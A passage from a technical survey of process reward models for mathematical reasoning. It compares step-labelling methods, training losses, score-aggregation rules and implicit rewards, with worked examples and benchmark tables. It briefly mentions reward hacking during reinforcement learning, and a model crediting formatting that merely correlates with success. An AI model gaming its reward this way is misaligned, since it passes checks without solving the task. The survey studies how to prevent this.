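The search is therefore more fragile than the basic algorithm, even with the same completer. Suppose each completion has a 5% chance of recovering from any prefix that contains an error. The chance that all eight fail is about 66%. To find the error at step 3, the basic algorithm needs all eight to fail once, at step 3. The search needs this to happen twice, at steps 4 and 3, which has a probability of about 44%. (Both figures ignore failures from correct prefixes.)

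Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, changed the test to make the search less sensitive to recoveries. Their method, EpicPRM, divides the estimated value of a prefix by that of the bare question, and counts the prefix as correct only if the ratio exceeds 0.5. If six of eight completions from the bare question succeed in the example above, a prefix needs more than three successes to pass. Step 4 then fails, step 2 passes, and step 3 fails, so the search finds the real error at step 3. The researchers chose 0.5 after comparing the ratio with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K, so the method still relies partly on human step labels.

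They estimate the value by weighting each completion by the logarithm of its perplexity, a measure of how surprising its text is to the model, because they considered a plain success rate too dependent on chance. As written, the formula gives more weight to surprising completions, which seems the opposite of what they intended.

### Adapting the number of completions

EpicPRM also adjusts the search to the difficulty of the question. Sun, Du and colleagues found in 22,000 wrong solutions that the first error tended to come earlier in harder questions. The method therefore moves the first test earlier by a quarter of the solution's length for hard questions, and later by the same amount for easy ones. To choose the number of completions, it starts with 16 from the question alone and adds more until at least ten have succeeded. The researchers compared how much computation three methods used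 on the same 800 wrong solutions, with 48 completions per test for the first two.

| Method | Prefixes tested | Completions | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary search | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| EpicPRM | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

EpicPRM generated 64% fewer tokens than the step-by-step method, and plain binary search generated 45% fewer. Nearly all of EpicPRM's additional saving came from using fewer completions per test, and moving the starting point saved only 81 tests. Binary search saved less than in the 16-step calculation because these solutions averaged only ten steps.

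The researchers used the method to label 50,000 steps and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM on them. When this PRM chose among 128 solutions from Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on MATH500 was 61.8%, compared with 55.8% for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data and 62.2% for one trained on PRM800K. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, and the three PRMs scored 35.5, 26.6 and 41.1 respectively. All three had the same base model, so the results are good evidence that a small dataset can beat a much larger one. However, EpicPRM's solutions came from newer generators than Math-Shepherd's, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

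In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) vary the number of completions from step to step, because a success rate near 50% is the hardest to estimate. With 16 completions, the standard error is 0.125 for a true rate of 0.5 and about 0.05 for a true rate of 0.05. Their method, AMCS, starts with six completions per step and sorts them into three groups by length and the model's confidence in them. It then adds completions to the group with the most uncertain success rate until the estimate is precise enough or the total reaches 32. Steps with a success rate between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 completions on average, and those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven. The researchers compared AMCS with using 16 completions for every step.

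AMCS's stopping rule works better for producing soft labels than for finding the first error. It stops sampling early on correct steps in hard questions because their value is clearly low, but a low value isn't enough to tell whether a step is correct.

The evidence for AMCS is also hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues wrote that their training problems came from MATH500 and GSM8K, which would make their MATH500 results unreliable as a test. On Olympiad-Bench, a set of harder competition problems, using their PRM to choose among four solutions gave scores 0.9 to 4.0 points higher than using a model trained on PRM800K, depending on the generator. Ma and colleagues did not compare AMCS with uniform sampling on the same problems and budget, so it is unknown how much adaptive sampling contributed.

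### Labels from the probability of the answer

Another approach generates no completions at all. It appends an answer directly to each prefix and reads off the probability that the language model assigns to it. If a step makes the reference answer more likely, it gets a good label. For a reference answer $a^*$, question $q$ and prefix $x_{1:t}$ (the first $t$ steps), the information gain is

$$\text{IG}_t = \log p(a^* \mid q, x_{1:t}) - \log p(a^* \mid q)$$

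A step can make every plausible answer more likely, including the wrong ones. Royer and colleagues therefore collect the correct and wrong answers from their sampled solutions. At each step, they subtract the log-probability of the most likely wrong answer from that of the most likely correct one. The net information gain is the change in this margin from its value given only the question. They label a step 1 if the gain exceeds a threshold.

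In the baker's problem, the reference answer was 168 and the model's wrong answer was 170. Suppose their log-probabilities are −5 and −5.5 before any steps, −2 and −4 after step 3, and −4 and −1.5 after the subtraction error in step 4. The reference answer's margin goes from 0.5 to 2 and then to −2.5, so its net gain from the starting margin is 1.5 at step 3 and −3 at step 4. With a threshold of zero, step 4 correctly gets the first 0 label.

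The method takes little compute because answers are usually short and the model processes the solution only once. In one comparison, it processed 110 million tokens, while OmegaPRM processed 820 million and labelling every prefix took 4.8 billion. The compute it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps, although each step takes more when answers are long, as with computer programs.

Royer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter PRM on these labels and used it to select answers on seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and medicine. It averaged 62.3%, against 60.3% for plain information gain and 52.2% for majority voting. Their ORM reached 62.1%, so the step labels added almost nothing to answer selection on average. They helped more on unfamiliar physics problems, where the PRM scored 14.7% and the ORM 10.4%. The PRM scored 73.2 on ProcessBench. The most useful comparison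 would have been with a PRM trained on sampled labels for the same solutions, but the researchers did not train one.

In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) labelled each step with the increase it caused in the reference answer's log-probability, minus the average increase for four wrong answers. They compared this method with sampling eight completions per step by labelling 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions both ways with the same 8-billion-parameter model. The new method took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens. The resulting PRM scored 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for the PRM trained on sampled labels. Sampling the label for only the first step, where probabilities were noisiest, raised the score to 36.8 and still took 70% less time than sampling every label.

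Part of this improvement may come from measuring the change at each step instead of the level reached. Lee, Hong and Lee also tested a sampling method that adds the change in success rate since the previous step, and it scored 36.6. It needed more computation than ordinary sampling, so probability-based labels still require less computation, but it is less clear that they are better than labels from sampling.

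The wrong answers were essential in this experiment. With labels based on the reference answer alone, the PRM ranked a correct step above a wrong one only 41.9% of the time, worse than chance. Yet Royer and colleagues also left wrong answers out of their plain information gain, and the PRM they trained on it scored 70.1 on ProcessBench. The results may differ because Royer and colleagues measured the gain from the whole prefix, while Lee, Hong and Lee measured the gain from a single step.

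## Training the reward model and combining its step scores

A PRM usually starts as a language model that can already solve math problems. Training on step labels teaches it to output a number after each step, and a separate rule combines those numbers into one score for the whole solution. The best rule and the choice between soft and hard labels both depend on what the labels measure.

### From labels to step scores

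A language model's last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team replaced that layer with a scalar head, two linear layers that output a single number. The Math-Shepherd researchers kept the layer and computed the score by comparing the probabilities of two special tokens, which stand for "has potential" and "no potential". They chose hard labels so that they could train the model this way with standard language-model training software.

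The reward model usually scores a step at its last token, often a line break. The computation at that token uses only the text up to that point, so later steps don't affect the score, and a single pass through a finished solution scores all of its steps.

For hard labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy. For soft labels, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used squared error, while *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, the OmegaPRM paper, used cross-entropy with fractional targets. Both losses push the score towards the average label, but they may learn at different speeds. Suppose the score $r$ comes from a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number $x$ into the range from 0 to 1. For a label $z$, the gradients with respect to $x$ are

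$$\text{cross-entropy: } r - z, \qquad \text{squared error: } 2(r-z)\,r(1-r)$$

A model trained with squared error is slower to correct a confident mistake than one trained with cross-entropy. If the label is 0.125 and the model outputs 0.99, the gradient is only 0.017 for squared error, compared with 0.865 for cross-entropy.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues removed every step after the first one labelled 0, because they considered the validity of later steps irrelevant. This also discards some misleading labels. In the eight-step example with an error at step 3, one completion from step 4 still reached the correct answer, so step 4 received a hard label of 1, which this rule would remove. However, the PRM never trains on steps that follow an error, although it has to score such steps when it selects answers.

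A PRM can also learn from comparisons between alternative next steps. If completions succeed with probability $p$ after step X and $q$ after step Y, the OmegaPRM researchers imagine one completion from each. X wins if only its completion succeeds, and a tie counts as half a win:

$$P(\text{X preferred}) = p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,pq + (1-p)(1-q)\,\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q)$$

If X has six successes out of eight and Y has two out of eight, the target is 0.75. The model learns to score the two steps so that the difference in their scores predicts this preference.

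### From step scores to a solution score

Best-of-N selection needs one score per solution. Suppose solution A has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, while solution B scores 0.7 at all four steps.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |
| Product | 0.29 | 0.24 | A |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |

Whether to combine step scores by taking their product or their minimum depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that all earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is valid. The minimum is a simpler rule that uses only the lowest step score. Lightman and colleagues, whose labellers judged each step directly, found little difference between the two.

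Soft labels from sampling instead train a PRM to estimate value, the probability that the solution will reach the reference answer from the current step. The scores in one solution are then successive forecasts of the same outcome, so multiplying them makes no sense. Suppose the forecast of rain on Sunday is 60% on Thursday, 80% on Friday and 95% on Saturday. The product is 46%, which isn't a meaningful probability, and the sensible forecast to use is Saturday's. Multiplying also penalises longer solutions, since five steps at 0.9 give 0.59 and ten give 0.35.

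If the scores are values, A's 0.4 means only that the solution looked unpromising at step 3, and the final 0.9 replaces that estimate. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues therefore recommended using the last score for PRMs trained on sampled labels. But the last step's label is the outcome label, so this rule uses the PRM much like an ORM. The researchers acknowledged that the rule departs from the purpose of a PRM.

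*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, the MiPS paper, compared ten rules using PRMs trained on soft labels. The maximum selected answers much better than the minimum or the product, both of which did worse than an ORM. The sum of the log-odds also did well:

$$\sum_t \log\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}$$

A step scored 0.99 adds 4.6 to this sum and one scored 0.9 adds 2.2, while a step scored 0.4 subtracts only 0.4. The researchers argued that rules for combining scores should emphasise high scores because the completer often fails after a correct step, so a low score is weak evidence of an error.

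Early steps usually had lower scores than later ones and rarely set the maximum, so the maximum rule seldom gave a wrong solution a high score just for an excellent first line. Early scores were also less useful, as accuracy rose when the researchers combined the scores of the last few steps, then usually fell when they added the early ones. On the MBPP programming problems, accuracy with the log-odds rule was 54.2% using all the steps and 57.8% using only the last three, compared with 56.8% for the ORM.

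The PRM's last score alone also beat the ORM in every MiPS experiment. Both models train on the same label for the last step, so training on partial solutions seems to help a model score complete ones.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues reported that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on sampled labels, and the product or minimum of the step scores worked best for PRMs trained on labels from people or a language-model judge. Their detailed results support this only in part. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on seven benchmarks when PRM scores were used to choose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Majority voting solved 66.2%.

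| PRM | Source of labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's data | sampling | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Math-Shepherd's released PRM | sampling | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral | sampling | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek | sampling | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | people | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | sampling, filtered by a judge | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

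The last score is best for only one of the four PRMs trained on unfiltered sampled labels, and for none of them when the solutions come from a 72-billion-parameter generator. The type of question also matters. The last score beat the product for all four PRMs on OlympiadBench, by 0.8 to 3.0 points, but did worse for all four on MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With RLHFlow-Mistral, for example, using the last score solved 64.0% of the MMLU STEM questions, compared with 69.5% for the product.

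The differences between rules are small partly because the minimum and the last score are often the same. In more than 40% of solutions, Math-Shepherd's released PRM gave its lowest score to the final step. Math-Shepherd also used hard labels, which push the scores of most correct steps towards 1, so multiplying them distorts the result less than multiplying true values would. For a new PRM, comparing the rules on held-out problems is safer than choosing one from theory.

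### Soft labels against hard labels

Comparisons of soft and hard labels have reached different conclusions. Math-Shepherd reports no substantial difference between PRMs trained on the two, judged by the final answers the PRMs selected, but gives no figures. It also compares both kinds of label with human judgements of 160 GSM8K steps. As the number of completions grew, the soft labels moved closer to the human ones and the hard labels did not, but this doesn't show which labels train a better PRM.

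The MiPS researchers tested both kinds of label with two aggregation rules on GSM8K. They sampled eight solutions to each of 2,000 training problems and eight completions per step, and trained PRMs from three 7-billion-parameter models. They again measured the percentage of correct final answers.

| Labels and rule | Llemma | Llemma, fine-tuned on MetaMath | Mistral, fine-tuned on MetaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
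| Soft, maximum | 54.7 | 72.4 | 80.3 |
| Soft, minimum | 51.2 | 70.1 | 77.8 |
| Hard, maximum | 50.2 | 68.9 | 78.1 |
| Hard, minimum | 52.4 | 70.8 | 79.2 |

In the MiPS experiment, soft labels score 2.2 to 4.5 points higher than hard labels when step scores are combined by taking the maximum, but 0.7 to 1.4 points lower with the minimum. The researchers had predicted this pattern because the two labels make different errors. A soft label underestimates a correct step when the completer fails afterwards, which distorts the minimum. A hard label overestimates a wrong step if even one completion reaches the right answer by luck, which distorts the maximum. The result of comparing labels under only one rule therefore depends partly on the rule. Math-Shepherd used the minimum, for which the gap in the MiPS experiment was smallest.

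The OmegaPRM paper reports how accurately a PRM classified individual steps. Accuracy was 70.1% when the PRM was trained on soft labels, 63.3% with hard labels and 64.2% with pairwise training. The small test set was built from MATH test problems, but the paper does not include an explanation of how its steps were labelled. If the labels came from sampling, the result shows only that training on soft labels makes a PRM better at predicting other sampled labels.

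The cut-off between "correct" and "wrong" could also affect this result. If each completion from a step has a 1/8 chance of success, a perfect soft-label PRM would score the step 0.125, while a perfect hard-label PRM would score it 0.66, the chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore classify the step as wrong for the soft-label PRM and correct for the hard-label PRM. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the model learned more from soft labels or whether they merely suited the cut-off.

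Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared hard and soft labels on Best-of-8 selection and on ProcessBench, where human experts marked the first error. With unfiltered labels, both scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, while on Best-of-8 hard labels scored 65.5% and soft labels 64.4%. They then kept only the examples where a language-model judge and the sampled labels agreed on the location of the first error, which reduced the training set from 3 million examples to 1.5 million. After this filtering, hard labels did substantially better than soft labels on both measures.

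They gave two reasons for this result. A step is either correct or incorrect, so giving correct steps labels below 1 blurs the distinction the PRM has to learn. Eight completions also give only a rough estimate of the success rate.

The filter itself probably contributed, because it brings hard labels closer to step correctness but leaves soft labels as estimates of value. It compares the judge's first error with the first step that has no successful completions, so in the data that passes, the hard labels agree with the judge at every step up to the first error. A valid step in a difficult question can still pass with a soft label of 0.125, because one successful completion is enough for a hard label of 1.

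The results conflict partly because the experiments used different measures of truth. ProcessBench tests whether steps are correct, which suits filtered hard labels, while the MiPS experiment tested final answers, for which an estimate of future success is useful. But Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also found hard labels better at selecting final answers. They normally scored each solution by the product of its step scores, which penalises a soft-label PRM for accurately giving correct steps values below 1. Differences in filtering and aggregation probably explain much of the rest, although no experiment has varied all three factors together. The OmegaPRM result can't support either side unless we know where its test labels came from.

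### Where to set the threshold

A hard label can use a threshold above zero. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on the unfiltered 3 million examples. Both Best-of-8 accuracy and ProcessBench scores fell as the threshold rose. The researchers recommended labelling a step wrong only if all eight completions fail.

One lucky completion can then get a wrong step labeled correct, as in the baker's problem, but higher thresholds create many false negatives. Suppose a step is correct but the completer reaches the right answer from it only a quarter of the time. With eight completions, the step gets a label of 1 about 90% of the time if one success is enough, and about 3% of the time if more than half must succeed. On difficult questions, a high threshold would label most valid steps as wrong.

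The best threshold probably depends on the completer and the questions. A threshold of zero would be less reliable with a completer that often recovers from mistakes. EpicPRM's relative threshold at least adjusts for question difficulty.

### Training objectives that link the steps

The ordinary PRM loss treats each label as a separate target, so it doesn't enforce any relationship between the scores within a solution. Several newer objectives are designed to enforce one.

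PQM (Wendi Li and Yixuan Li, 2025) trains the model to rank steps by their Q-values, a reinforcement-learning term for the expected success after an action. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linking Process to Outcome* that learning only an order may leave scores from different solutions incomparable, although Best-of-N depends on comparing them. Adding the same constant to every score in a solution doesn't change the ranking, so scores of 2, 3 and −1 rank the steps the same way as 12, 13 and 9.

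This weakness was modest in their experiments. They pooled solutions to different questions and used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well the scores separated right solutions from wrong ones. On MATH500, PQM reached 0.776 and an ordinary PRM reached 0.781. But PQM was better at choosing among 128 solutions to the same MATH500 problem. Its choices were correct 55.8% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the ordinary PRM.

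Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, gave a PRM two scalar heads. One predicts whether the steps so far are correct, using labels from the language model DeepSeek-V3. The other predicts future success, using soft labels from eight completions per step. Their model, BiRM, trains both heads with squared error and combines their outputs as

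$$f_t = g_t + \beta h_t$$

where $g_t$ summarises the correctness of the steps so far, $h_t$ is the predicted chance of success and $\beta$ is a weight. The idea comes from A\*, a route-finding algorithm that adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost remaining. If two partial solutions are both free of errors but one has chosen a hopeless method, only $h_t$ can separate them.

On PRMBench, a test of error detection, a model trained to predict correctness was better at finding errors in early steps, while one trained to predict future success was better in later steps. This fits the MiPS finding that models trained on sampled labels give less useful scores for early steps.

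For PRMs built from Qwen2.5-7B, BiRM solved an average of 68.3% of problems across three benchmarks when choosing among 128 to 512 solutions. An ordinary PRM and a PRM trained on sampled labels each solved 66.3%. Chen and colleagues used a different $\beta$ for each benchmark, ranging from 1.0 to 3.5 across their models. If they chose these values using the test problems, part of the gain comes from tuning.

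The BiRM paper also compares ways to label the future-success head. Soft labels beat hard ones in all eight comparisons, but by at most 0.7 points. Copying the outcome label to every step, which needs no completions, scored 0 to 2.3 points below soft labels. Most of BiRM's benefit may therefore be available without the compute needed to sample completions.

Conditional reward modelling, the method that Zhang, Shan and colleagues propose, makes it legitimate to multiply step scores. The model predicts $h_t$, which here means the probability that step $t$ puts the solution beyond recovery, given that no earlier step did. The probability that the solution is still sound after step $t$ is then

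$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t}(1-h_k)$$

Each factor already takes the earlier steps into account, so the product follows from the chain rule of probability. For a solution of $T$ steps with a correct final answer, the loss is $-\log S_T$. For a wrong solution whose first bad step is $z$, it is

$$-\log(1-S_T) \;-\; \log\left[h_z\prod_{t=1}^{z-1}(1-h_t)\right]$$

Suppose the labels for a five-step solution place the first error at step 4, and the model predicts $h = 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2$. Then $S_5$ is about 0.12, the first term is 0.12 and the second is 0.54. Swapping the last two predictions, so that the 0.8 falls on step 5, leaves $S_5$ and the first term unchanged but raises the second term to 1.93, because the first term depends only on whether the model predicts an error somewhere in the solution, while the second depends on where.

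$S_t$ differs from the value of a prefix, which is the likelihood of eventually reaching the correct answer, although Zhang, Shan and colleagues describe it that way. $S_t$ starts at 1 before the first step and can only fall, whereas the value of a hard question starts low and rises as a solution makes progress. The method also assumes that every step is sound if the final answer is correct, so when a solution reaches the correct answer despite errors, training teaches the model to approve those errors.

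Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained all their reward models on Math-Shepherd's dataset with the same base models, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the base, their method solved 56.6% of MATH500 when choosing among 128 solutions, 2.0 points more than an ordinary PRM. With eight solutions, the ordinary PRM did better by 1.2 points.

The gains were larger in beam search, which uses the scores to decide which partial solutions to extend. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base and 100 candidates, beam search with conditional modelling solved 64.1% of MATH500, compared with 61.1% for PQM and 60.1% for the ordinary PRM. The researchers also report that conditional modelling resists reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

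The conditional objective still relies on step labels. When the researchers dropped the term that locates the first error, selecting from more solutions lowered accuracy on MATH500, from 47.0% with eight solutions to 38.2% with 128. Using the term for just 10% of the wrong solutions raised accuracy with 128 solutions to 47.6%, and using it for all the wrong solutions raised accuracy to 56.6%.

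## Step rewards learned without labelling any step

When Chen and colleagues copied the outcome label to every step instead of sampling completions, BiRM lost at most 2.3 points. Outcome labels may therefore be enough to train a step scorer, and several methods use only these. The best known, the implicit PRM, is an ORM with an unusual reward formula.

### A reward that splits into steps

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed, and training changes the other copy, $\pi_\theta$. For a solution $w$ with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the reward is the scaled log ratio of the probabilities that the two models give it:

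$$r_\theta(w) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}$$

The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.05. A solution has a positive reward if training has made it more likely. The loss is the usual ORM cross-entropy on the outcome label $y$, with the sigmoid of the reward, $\sigma(r_\theta(w))$, as the score.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm turns the reward into a sum:

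$$r_\theta(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w_i \mid w_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w_i \mid w_{<i})}$$

The reward for a step is the part of this sum that comes from the step's own tokens. Suppose the two models give these log-probabilities to a three-step version of the wrong solution about the baker:

| Step | Reference model | Trained model | Step reward | Partial sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
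| 1. 96 rolls, 72 of them at 2 dollars | −9 | −5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2. 96 − 72 = 26 rolls remain | −7 | −31 | −1.20 | −1.00 |
| 3. 144 + 26 = 170 dollars | −6 | −10 | −0.20 | −1.20 |

The total is −1.20, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.23, and the loss for a wrong solution is 0.26. The step rewards correctly single out the subtraction error in step 2. But rewards of −0.40 for each of the three steps would give the same total and loss, so training on this solution alone doesn't teach the model to score step 2 lower than the others. It can learn to do so only from other solutions, such as correct ones that share step 1.

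### What the proposition proves

Yuan and colleagues justify the split with a proposition about the partial sums. Let $Q_t$ be the sum up to the end of step $t$. Then

$$Q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{\,r_\theta(w)/\beta}\right]$$

where the expectation runs over all the ways in which the reference model might complete the solution from that prefix. The proof is short. The quantity $e^{r_\theta(w)/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is the ratio for the prefix times the ratio for the rest. Averaging the second factor over the reference model's completions gives $\sum \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}} = \sum \pi_\theta = 1$, so only the ratio for the prefix remains.

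This identity holds for any two language models, including a badly trained pair. It shows that a partial sum agrees with the rewards that the same model would give to completed solutions, but not whether those rewards are accurate or whether a step is valid. The training set also contains few of the completions that the average covers, because sampled solutions usually diverge early.

$Q_t$ is an exponential average of the outcome reward, weighted towards the best completion, although Yuan and colleagues call it an exact expectation. If one of eight equally likely completions has a reward of 0.1 and the other seven have −0.5, the plain average is −0.425, while $Q_t$ is −0.004. The researchers prove that $Q_t$ always lies between the average and the maximum, and argue that it should avoid both the underestimates of soft labels and the overestimates of hard ones. However, the proof concerns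 the model's own rewards, whereas soft and hard labels count answers that match the reference answer.

The identity also limits how large the rewards can be, because the partial sum is zero before the first step. If the reference model solves a question half the time, the average reward of its correct solutions is at most $0.05 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.035$, which corresponds to a score of 0.51. The scores can still rank solutions, but they aren't probabilities that a solution is correct.

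### Cost and accuracy against sampled labels

To compare their method with sampled labels, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics questions. They trained implicit PRMs on the outcome labels and reimplemented Math-Shepherd on the same solutions. Math-Shepherd needed 38.8 times as much computation for data collection and training as the cross-entropy version of the implicit PRM.

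They also tried DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on pairs of a right and a wrong solution to the same question and minimises $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(w_{\text{right}}) - r_\theta(w_{\text{wrong}}))$. KTO is another preference-training loss that doesn't need pairs. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved by choosing among 4, 16 or 64 solutions, averaged over these three sample sizes and three generators. A solution's score was its lowest step reward.

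| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained, scoring by its own log-probabilities | 45.8 |
| Implicit PRM, KTO | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd, reimplemented | 47.8 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 48.4 |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 50.4 |

The implicit PRM uses far less compute than sampled labels and beats them when trained with cross-entropy or DPO, but does worse with KTO. The language model scores 45.8 before any reward training, so much of this accuracy comes from what it had already learned about which solutions look right. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary ORM trained on the same solutions, so it can't show whether splitting the reward into steps helped. Used alone, the cross-entropy version did worse than majority voting, but combining the two did better than either.

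Yuan and colleagues then trained the DPO model further on Math-Shepherd's step labels, but the average of the nine results did not improve (50.4 without the labels and 50.1 with them). They warned against concluding that step labels are useless, because the sampled labels were noisy and their training method may not have been the best. The loss they printed supports this caution, because it uses the absolute value of each step reward, so a correct step with a negative reward would become more negative.

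Scoring with an implicit PRM requires running two models, the PRM itself and a reference model. This raised the total computing time for Best-of-N by half with a 7-billion-parameter generator and by 10% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Dropping the reference model during scoring did not reduce accuracy in the tests. Training also made the model worse at solving problems itself, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 45.2% to 25.8% with DPO and to 28.6% with cross-entropy.

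### PRIME: updating the reward model during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing, and a fixed reward model gradually has to score solutions unlike any it was trained on. Refreshing it with sampled labels would be expensive. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, estimate that such labels take about ten times as many samples as outcome labels. Their method, PRIME, updates an implicit PRM on data that reinforcement learning produces anyway:

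1. The policy writes several solutions to each question.
2. A program compares the final answers with the reference answer.
3. The implicit PRM takes a training step on these solutions, using the cross-entropy loss and the new outcome labels.
4. The PRM gives every token a reward, the scaled log ratio for that token.
5. The algorithm combines the token rewards with the outcome labels and updates the policy.

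The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes the combination in step 5. PRIME compares each solution's rewards with the average for the other solutions to the same question. If two of four solutions are right, the outcome part is $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$ for a right one and $0 - 2/3 = -2/3$ for a wrong one. PRIME then adds the token rewards from the current token onwards, so the total can vary within a solution.

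The reward model needs no training data of its own before reinforcement learning begins. According to the model card for *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, the policy the researchers trained this way, the reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct used 618,000 in-house examples and a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Cui and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.1% over the fine-tuned model, and better results than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven reasoning benchmarks with a tenth of its training data. But the improvement includes what the policy learned from the outcome rewards, so it doesn't show how much the token rewards contributed.

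*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents. It treats each action as a step and trains the log ratio with a DPO-style loss on pairs of attempts at the same task.

### Training every prefix on the outcome

The three-step example showed that the implicit PRM's loss fixes only the total reward. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that this makes the step rewards unreliable, because the model can credit formatting or other features that happen to go with success. They keep the log ratio but train it at every token. At each token, they divide the partial sum by the number of tokens so far and train the result to predict the outcome label, with a margin that pushes the scores of right and wrong solutions apart.

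This resembles sampling with $N = 1$, since the rest of the solution serves as the only completion from each prefix. A single completion gives a poor label for its prefix, but similar prefixes recur across solutions. "12 × 8 = 96 rolls" opens both right and wrong solutions, so the model learns a middling score for it, while prefixes containing "26 rolls remain" almost always lead to wrong answers and get a low score. As with soft labels, the target is the value of the prefix rather than the correctness of the step.

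With a 0.6-billion-parameter base model, this change raised answer-selection accuracy from 25.1% to 28.1% and the average ProcessBench score from 25.4 to 39.1. With an 8-billion-parameter model, answer-selection accuracy barely changed, from 46.7% to 46.8%. Gao and colleagues also compared rewards for reinforcement learning. Their baseline was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) with only outcome rewards. GRPO scores each solution relative to others sampled for the same question. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

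| Base model | GRPO, outcome rewards | PRIME | GRPO with prefix-trained rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

PRIME scores less than a point higher than plain GRPO on the two Qwen models and lower than it on the two Llama models. Prefix training scores higher than PRIME in every row, but clearly outperforms outcome rewards only on Qwen.

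### FreePRM: guessed labels with room for doubt

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains an ordinary step classifier on guessed labels. As in ORM training, every step gets the whole solution's outcome label, so the valid steps in a failed solution count as wrong.

To reduce the harm from such labels, the model divides its probability for each step among three options: right, wrong and a "buffer" for steps it can't judge. The buffer counts towards whichever label the step received:

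$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\left[\,y\log(p_t^{\text{right}} + b_t\,p_t^{\text{buffer}}) + (1-y)\log(p_t^{\text{wrong}} + b_t\,p_t^{\text{buffer}})\,\right]$$

Suppose a failed solution contains a valid step, and the model assigns that step probabilities of 0.3 for right, 0.2 for wrong and 0.5 for the buffer. The loss is $-\ln(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.36$ with the buffer on ($b_t = 1$) and $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ with it off ($b_t = 0$). Training without the buffer pushes the model harder towards the false label.

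Sun and colleagues observed that if the buffer is always on, the model can put all its probability there and learn nothing. They therefore switch it on at random, with probability $p_t^{\text{buffer}}$. Their proof that this prevents the collapse seems to have a sign error, because the negative gradient they derive would make gradient descent increase the probability the model puts on the buffer. A model that puts 0.99 on the buffer and 0.01 on the given label has an expected loss of only 0.05. However, the method can still work in practice if training treats each random switch as fixed, because the rare steps with the buffer off then push probability out of it.

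The last step has no buffer and a larger weight $\alpha_T$, because the outcome label is most reliable there. The larger weight mattered most. With a fifth of the training data, the average ProcessBench score was 28.5 without the random switch or the extra weight, 34.3 with the switch alone, and 49.1 with both.

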